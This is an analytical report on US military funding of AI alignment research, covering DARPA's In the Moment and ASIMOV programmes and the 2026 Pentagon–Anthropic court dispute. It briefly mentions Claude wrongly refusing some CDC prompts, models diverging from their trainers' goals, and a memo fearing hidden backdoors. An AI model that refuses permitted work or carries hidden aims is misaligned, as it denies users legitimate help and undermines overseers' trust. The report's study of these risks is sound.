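The fullest study of this question for AI is *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, by Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024). They started with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants website, narrowed them to 9,292 from the Defense Department, and kept the 7,187 that were in PDF format. These date from late 2007 to late 2023.

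They used software to search the documents, group calls that the department reissued regularly, and sort passages by topic. Then they closely read a selection that included three long-running series of calls for basic research and some of the 101 search results for DARPA and AI.

Widder and colleagues conclude that the department and researchers enlist each other. The department funds work on military problems, and the researchers' techniques shape how it describes those problems. Techniques tended to appear in solicitations shortly after they became prominent in academic research. One call on how beliefs form first used the term "belief formation" and later "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then in use. The department's preferred framework also changed with academic fashion, from control theory in the late 2000s to network science around 2012, and later to AI.

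The department wasn't always keen on deep learning. In one 2018 call it referred to the method's "crippling fragility", and it forbade deep learning in several solicitations. But in a 2021 call it predicted, without citing evidence, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years.

Widder and colleagues also describe a repeated argument they call "one small problem", in which a funder praises an existing method, says it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and asks for research to fix this. For instance, a funder might praise reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) for its success at chess and Go, then question whether it applies to practical problems. The solicitation for In the Moment fits this pattern quite well, since it contrasts labelled photographs with battlefield triage. But so do most grant proposals, including those to civilian funders,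 because scientists normally justify new work by pointing to a gap in the old.

Their strongest finding concerns the label "basic research". Researchers can't assume from it that their work has no military purpose. The Navy's moral cognition grant, for example, came from one of the three series they studied. The call defined basic research as having no specific application or product in mind, but it also required applicants to describe the potential impact on military capabilities and suggested demonstrations in damage control aboard ships. Arkin's work on armed robots also seems to have counted as basic research, since the budget code on his final report matches the Army's main line for it.

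The study can't show how far the money changed anyone's research, because solicitations describe what an agency hopes to buy, not what researchers did with the money. Widder and colleagues describe their reading as indicative rather than comprehensive, and they didn't compare the solicitations with those of a civilian funder. If the National Science Foundation's solicitations moved from network science to AI at the same time, the military may have been following the field.

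### Alignment and trust in DARPA's 2026 calls

DARPA's offices also publish general calls for ideas that don't fit an existing programme. Two from 2026 treat alignment very differently.

In DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), published on 22 June, the office aims both to give soldiers "trustworthy, understandable AI" and to mitigate "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests". Serving "human interests" is a broader goal than matching one surgeon's attributes, and it is closer to what civilian safety researchers mean by alignment.

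However, the call has only one sentence on alignment, which isn't among the criteria for judging proposals. Reviewers do consider plans for resilient software, and the office prefers formal methods, which provide mathematical evidence that a program does what it should. A bidder with a proof technique would therefore find clearer guidance in the call than one with a theory of human values.

DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), from 28 August, doesn't list alignment, values or trust in AI as aims. Its closest reference is to "human-AI (artificial intelligence) ecosystems" as one kind of complex system. The omission is weak evidence that the office has lost interest, because the call is for topics outside its current programmes and describes each technical area in only a sentence or so.

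The two calls show that part of DARPA was still open to alignment proposals in the summer of 2026, even after the Pentagon's AI strategy that January, though they don't indicate how much money, if any, will follow.

### Choosing the problem

A patron can influence research most directly by choosing which problems to fund. The Information Processing Techniques Office strongly encourages researchers to approach a programme manager before submitting even a short abstract. It rejects abstracts that lack "mission-specific synthesis". By the time the office sees a full proposal, the applicant has probably adapted the idea to military needs.

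Researchers can also influence their patrons, as Arkin did when he persuaded the Army to fund a subject it hadn't asked for. A researcher who proposes the idea is less likely to have changed direction for the money. Tufts's list of publications from the Navy project includes papers on robots' emotions from 2011 and 2012, before the grant began. This suggests that the team was already working on related topics and that the Navy was partly paying it to continue that work.

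The best test of whether an award changes what researchers study would compare those who narrowly won one with those who narrowly lost. Suppose 20 similar teams propose research on medics' values and DARPA funds ten. If eight of the winners and seven of the losers publish on the subject over the next five years, the award made little difference to what they studied. If eight winners but only one loser do, it made a large difference. DARPA could make this comparison, but outsiders generally can't because they don't know who lost.

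Even this test would miss the effect of the solicitation on all 20 teams, some of which might never have thought about triage without it. Detecting that effect would require comparing the teams' proposals with their earlier work, which is difficult when researchers have depended on defence money for most of their careers. Arkin (2014) listed six past DARPA projects, along with support from the Army and Navy, in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a talk to a defence industry audience. His record before the ethics grant therefore doesn't show what he would have done without military funding.

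In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical scientists responded to National Institutes of Health calls for research on particular topics. He found that scientists needed a substantial amount of expected funding to move even slightly away from their existing work. If this is also true of AI researchers, targeted calls mostly attract people who already work close to the topic, and a small programme won't redirect many others.

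*Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), by Sabrina Howell and colleagues, compares small firms that narrowly won or lost Air Force research awards. Winning led to more patents, more venture capital and more military contracts outside the small-business programme when the Air Force let firms propose their own ideas. When it specified the topic, winning had little measurable effect beyond making firms more likely to win further awards of the same kind. The study measured firms' success rather than their choice of subject, but it suggests that a narrow call for proposals can support a group of specialist contractors without doing much for the wider field.

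### Choosing the measure of success

A patron can leave researchers free to choose their methods and still direct them by deciding how to score the results. Widder and colleagues cite work by Gururaja and others on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The Defense Department significantly affected that field's research and culture when it switched from patient funding to regular benchmark tests.

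A funder can influence researchers it doesn't fund, because anyone can adopt the measures developed in its programmes. The Explainable AI programme required user studies, and *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), written by participants in the programme, reports that it was hard to develop reasonable quantitative measures for them. Researchers from the programme went on to publish ways to measure people's satisfaction with explanations, their trust in the system and their understanding of it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites that work five years after the programme ended.

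If researchers without DARPA money start to use alignment scores based on individual attributes, or to report delegation preference as a sign of success, that would be evidence that In the Moment has shaped research beyond the teams it funded. The significance of the change would depend on what those researchers stopped measuring. A laboratory that adds delegation preference to its existing safety tests has gained a measure, but one that uses it to replace tests of medical accuracy has changed its idea of a good system. If the funded teams drop the measures as soon as their contracts end, DARPA's influence on them lasted only as long as its funding.

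DARPA seems to recognise that metrics can discourage good ideas. In its August 2026 call, the Defense Sciences Office described new kinds of contract that pay for carrying out the research "rather than meeting aggressive metrics", to encourage riskier proposals. DARPA's In the Moment and ASIMOV programmes, by contrast, set numerical targets at the start.

### Training and hiring people

Grants also pay for students, who may keep working on a subject for decades. Arkin's $300,000 grant supported three graduate students half-time and one undergraduate part-time. On its reporting form, the Army asked how many of the project's graduating undergraduates intended to work for the Defense Department. The answer was none, but the question shows that the Army was interested in the students as well as the software.

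The department often states this aim openly. Widder and colleagues quote the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowships, which fund ambitious basic research by university scientists, as seeking to train students "for the defense workforce". DARPA's Defense Sciences Office now offers universities up to $150,000 a year on top of a research award to support one graduate student or postdoctoral researcher. The recipient must be a US citizen, and the office says the purpose is to develop "clearable scientific talent", meaning people who could get a security clearance.

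This money can affect who enters a field as well as what they study. A professor with the award has a reason to choose an American applicant over an equally good foreign one. The effect could be considerable across a university where the military is a major funder, such as Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, according to Widder and colleagues.

Stuart Leslie made a historical version of this argument about the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993). He found that military priorities had entered laboratories, courses and textbooks, so they also reached students who never worked on a military contract.

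Researchers could test whether this is happening in alignment research by following the students whom In the Moment supported and comparing them with classmates who had similar interests but civilian funding. Redirection would show up as a lasting difference between the two groups in what they study or who employs them. The researchers would also need to know what the students wanted beforehand, because a student who already hopes to work for a defence contractor is more likely to join such a project. In the Moment's first graduates are still early in their careers, so it's too soon for a confident answer.

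### Controlling publication

A patron can also affect a field by deciding what other researchers can read. Publication terms vary widely. The Navy's moral cognition grant had to be unclassified, and ASIMOV's solicitation restricted publication more than In the Moment's did.

In both 2026 calls, DARPA invites applicants to say whether they consider their work fundamental research, which they can normally publish freely, but the government has "sole discretion" to decide. The Information Processing Techniques Office says it is policy to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Even so, a university that accepts only unrestricted work can't be sure of the terms until it negotiates the award.

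A sponsor may influence research even when it is published openly. Townes published freely, but Forman thought the Navy had helped to choose the subject. Open publication does at least let critics examine the research. Sireesh Gururaja criticises his own funder in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, which he wrote with two co-authors. He acknowledges there that military money partly supports his work, though it didn't fund that study.

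Control over publication would show up as differences between what teams planned and what they released. Researchers could compare the experiments promised in contracts with the published results, and check whether unfavourable findings were published late or not at all. They could also ask funded teams what they removed after a review, or never submitted because they expected a refusal. A missing paper is ambiguous by itself, since academics with civilian grants also leave disappointing results unpublished. Stronger evidence would be if DARPA's teams published their successes at about the same rate as civilian teams but far fewer of their failures.

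## Who decides the values: critics, defenders and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A funder's influence on research can be good or bad, depending partly on whether the problems it pays researchers to work on are worth solving. Critics and defenders of In the Moment and ASIMOV disagree about that. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had a related dispute over what the military could use Claude for, and it reached the courts.

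### Early reactions to In the Moment

The medical magazine Proto (2022) asked outside experts about In the Moment while DARPA was still reviewing proposals. Sara Gerke, a law professor at Penn State who studies health care AI, wanted a model whose reasoning people could interpret, because in triage one person might have to die so that another could live. She warned about automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine, which can be especially common in emergencies. She also asked whether medics who disagreed with the tool's decisions would have to follow them.

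The answer to that last question is uncomfortable under DARPA's design, which takes the human off the loop, so no medic reviews the decision. The programme has done better on interpretability, because Kitware's later methods let a user inspect the model's ratings.

Michael Pinsky, a professor of critical care medicine at the University of Pittsburgh, was more optimistic. He described triage as a form of prediction, which machine learning does well. One project used heart rate and other vital signs to predict which emergency patients would remain stable, and its predictions were right 80% of the time. Pinsky said no human method could match that.

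But DARPA set up In the Moment for questions that have no right answer, and whether a patient remains stable is not one of them. If Pinsky is right, developers could do much of the useful work in automated triage without measuring anyone's values.

### Obedience to a commander

One objection is that military money turns alignment into obedience. DARPA's descriptions of its programs give this some support. Adherence to the commander's intent is a key part of ASIMOV, and Turek rejected built-in values for In the Moment partly because the commander's intent changes.

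Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued more generally that governments shouldn't have unlimited use of AI. His January 2026 essay called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the essay in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's favour. In February 2026, Amodei wrote that in a narrow set of cases AI can undermine democratic values instead of defending them.

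Amodei was discussing commercial models, but the argument also applies to DARPA's programmes. A system aligned only with its commander would carry out an unlawful order that a soldier could refuse.

Defenders can reply that DARPA never asked for blind obedience. ASIMOV's values include the laws of war, and DARPA suggested testing weapons on commands that create legal dilemmas. Defenders can add that a drone that ignored its commander and followed its own idea of ethics would also be unsafe.

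This reply counters the charge of blind obedience but doesn't settle whether the law is a sufficient limit. Amodei thinks it isn't, because AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

### Lending legitimacy to delegation

Research on ethics can make the ethical problem look solved. Noel Sharkey had a related worry about the Navy's grant in 2014, that the military would extend moral robots to lethal weapons.

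The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict, objects on legal grounds to delegation itself. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* argued that the law of war requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that those people remain accountable. Decision-support systems must therefore support human decisions without hindering or replacing them.

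The ICRC doesn't oppose such systems altogether. It suggested they could track civilians and alert forces to their presence, or recognise the emblems that mark protected people and buildings. It is mainly concerned that a person under pressure might launch an attack based only on the system's output, and so become a "human rubber stamp". It also warned that training data can quickly become useless once a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other.

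In the Moment aims to take the human off the loop, which conflicts with this position. The ICRC's legal argument is mainly about attacks, but its recommendation covers any decision that puts the life or dignity of people affected by armed conflict at risk, which would include triage. ASIMOV conflicts with the position less directly, because it only tests weapons. But on the ICRC's view, a high readiness score could never show that a particular attack was lawful, so a person would still have to judge that.

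The best reply came from T. J. Klausutis, ASIMOV's manager, who told DARPA's news service that evaluating whether autonomous weapons comply with ethical norms was "a conversation we have to have – the sooner, the better". Research can also give reasons against delegating decisions to AI. Kitware's team, for example, concluded that its simulated drone shouldn't operate where bystanders are likely.

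The objection would be much weaker if a bad result could block a weapon's adoption. ASIMOV's ethics advisers can't veto a benchmark, and the programme has no power over what the armed services buy. So the research could make delegation look more respectable without making it any safer. But no system from either programme is publicly known to be in use in the field, so critics can't yet point to a case where this has happened.

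### Steering towards bad values

Steerable methods can serve users with bad values as well as good ones, as Hu and colleagues acknowledged about their own.

One reply is that the added danger is small, because anyone with a language model can already tell it to be unfair. The contractors' methods mainly make the model follow such instructions more reliably. That reliability matters more in a field hospital than in a chatbot, because a consistent bias could affect every casualty.

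A better reply is that someone has to choose a fixed system's values too, and may choose badly. Limiting the range of values in advance, as Sorensen and colleagues proposed, avoids some of the problems of both approaches. For triage, the law already sets one limit. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine which wounded soldiers are treated first. A system that put its own unit's casualties first would break that rule, however closely it matched its medic.

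### Attention to loss of control

Some safety researchers worry most about capable AI escaping human control, and funding research on matching AI to a surgeon's priorities may draw attention away from that risk. Their concern has a sound basis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed as undisputed that language models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when the models act with little or no supervision. In the Moment's tests don't measure this risk, although ASIMOV's requirement to inspect a weapon's intermediate reasoning is somewhat relevant.

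It is harder to show that the programmes drew money or researchers away from work on loss of control. The money came from the defence budget and went largely to defence contractors and cognitive scientists. Myers's study of biomedical scientists suggests that small targeted programmes mostly attract people who already work in related fields. Without the programmes, a student or a well-known language-model researcher might have studied loss of control instead, but DARPA probably didn't draw many people away from it.

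The Pentagon also has its own reason to fund that research. In a March 2026 memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He feared sabotage by the company, whereas safety researchers worry that a model could acquire hidden aims in training without anyone intending it. But addressing either worry would require ways to find behaviour that ordinary tests miss. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same problem applies to the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's competitors.

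### If armed forces will use AI anyway

Defenders argue that armed forces will use AI whatever researchers do, so the forces should fund work to make it accountable. The first claim is clearly true. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a blog post, describes decision-support systems as fully integrated into current conflicts, where forces use them to plan attacks, choose targets and assess the results. Michael told senators in May 2026 that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used its generative AI tools, up from 80,000 before it launched its own platform, GenAI.mil.

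The second part is also reasonable. The ICRC itself wants governments to legally review AI that affects how forces use weapons, and those reviews need good tests.

It is difficult to get anyone to use the research. In the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy, Pete Hegseth ordered officials to make the latest models available to troops within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also wanted officials to decide which AI projects to keep funding mainly by measuring usage and "mission impact". One of his priority projects would develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A benchmark that takes months to run would miss the 30-day deadline unless Hegseth made an exception for it.

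Defenders also argue that open data and difficult test cases benefit everyone. Turek told Proto that DARPA couldn't fund many teams but wanted "to share results with a large research community", and the triage scenarios and code are public. But the clearest reuse so far has been by teams DARPA also paid. Wider use by civilian laboratories would be much better evidence of a general benefit.

### What the Pentagon buys from AI laboratories

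DARPA's programmes are small compared with the Pentagon's purchases of commercial AI models, which their developers have already trained. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That is more than eight times the known awards in DARPA's two programmes, although it is also a maximum, not the amount paid.

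Other laboratories have similar arrangements. Michael said in May that the department had signed agreements with "virtually all" the leading developers to put their models on classified networks, according to the transcript of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal in late February. In *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* (National Defense University), Annett and Giordano discuss plans to add Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, and consider the initiative a shift in who has authority to make decisions.

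In his strategy, Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July 2026. Under that wording, a supplier can't forbid a use that the law allows.

### Two limits on Claude

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

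Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. That is a judgement about competence, which better models or tests could eventually change. Its objection to surveillance was mainly about values and the law, and a more capable model might make that problem worse.

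On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March. Even so, Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

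The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument about who should be in charge. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide the fate of the armed forces. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

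There is little evidence of an actual veto. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A commander would understandably find that unacceptable. But Anthropic later offered a clause stating that its licence gave it no right to "control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision‑making", according to sworn testimony by its head of policy, Sarah Heck, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

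### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She relied partly on Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had increased as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. She also thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he banned it. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

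The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The case concerned a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced limits it disliked.

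The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning that the Pentagon acted only after Amodei refused the contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay.

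The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the two laws use different definitions and the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower one. The judges do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the break. Lin's evidence better explains why the government went beyond ending the contract, and her case also covered broader measures, including Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

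On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to presumptively cover every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

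For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government (Associated Press, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode).

Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two in the California court's account of the negotiations. The article also repeats CNBC's report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

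### Who sets a deployed model's values

The California case produced an unusually detailed account of who controls a model after a government buys it. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions, running software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and making users agree to a usage policy.

The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a separate version of Claude over which Anthropic has less control. Once the model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or read what users type. The monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The usage policy is a contractual promise with no technical means of enforcement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

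The developer therefore has most of its influence through training, before delivery, after which the customer has most of the control. Training can still matter a great deal after delivery. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

The most important part of the September ruling for alignment research is its treatment of training. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain tasks, that training can now help to justify banning the model from military systems, even if the developer meant well. The Pentagon would still have to find that a ban was necessary and that milder measures weren't reasonably available. But the ruling gives suppliers a commercial reason to sell models that take on the customer's values, as DARPA had wanted from In the Moment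 since 2022.

The Pentagon does want models to have some built-in values, however. It has objected to ideological "tuning" and written its own neutrality rules for suppliers. Its dispute with Anthropic was about who may set the limits.

Congress could set the values instead. At the May hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin described a bill she had introduced to keep a human involved in life-and-death decisions, require a human decision to launch nuclear weapons, and prevent domestic surveillance. She asked Michael how the country could keep its values and still win the AI race against China. In reply, he talked about computer chips, electricity, investment and the theft of American technology. A law would at least give the choice to elected legislators, and it would apply to every supplier.

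### Buying a model and paying for research

The dispute shows that a large customer can press a supplier hard to loosen its limits, and that the supplier can refuse if it is willing to lose the business. It is poor evidence of how DARPA treats researchers, because Anthropic had a finished product that the Pentagon wanted to use without restrictions. In a research programme, the agency chooses the goal before work starts, so a team that dislikes the goal can decline to bid without the disagreement becoming public.

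A research team would also struggle to impose limits like Anthropic's. For In the Moment, DARPA required bidders to justify offering the government less than unlimited rights to their software. A team that wanted to forbid a particular military use would have had to argue for that before winning funding.

DARPA-funded teams have published inconvenient results, such as the drone's failures near civilians and the weak link between alignment and trust. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is over a software licence, and it doesn't show that the Pentagon punishes researchers for such results. The published examples can't show whether other results went unpublished, but they are more relevant to research funding than the dispute is.

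The dispute could still affect research through DARPA, which funds In the Moment and ASIMOV. Michael, who wrote the case against Anthropic, told the senators that DARPA was among the organisations he had consolidated under his leadership. He might favour programmes that leave the choice of values to the military, though DARPA was already doing that before he arrived.

The ban may also limit which models researchers can study. The National Law Review describes a standard clause that prohibits contractors from using banned products "as part of the performance of the contract". A team whose DARPA contract included that clause presumably couldn't test its steering methods on Claude. The loss is probably small so far, because the published experiments mostly used openly available models and OpenAI's GPT models.

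### Whether safety researchers accept military money

Anthropic is itself a safety-focused organisation that accepts military money. It took the $200 million agreement and allowed its models to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. It objected to two uses and was willing to keep working for the Pentagon if those stayed off limits.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed in its support in March 2026, in their personal capacities. The brief is evidence that some people at those companies opposed the Pentagon's treatment of a supplier, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed or whether the signatories would accept a defence grant themselves.

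University researchers have also accepted defence funding. Yejin Choi and Heng Ji joined Kitware's team for In the Moment, and Sireesh Gururaja co-wrote a critique of Pentagon funding while partly supported by it. But a list of funded researchers makes acceptance look more common than it is, because it omits people who decline to apply.

A survey of safety researchers would need to ask about particular projects and contract terms. One researcher might help build triage software but refuse to work on a weapons benchmark, as Sharkey's 2014 comments suggest he would have. Another might accept either project, but only if they could publish the results or if the contract ruled out certain uses.
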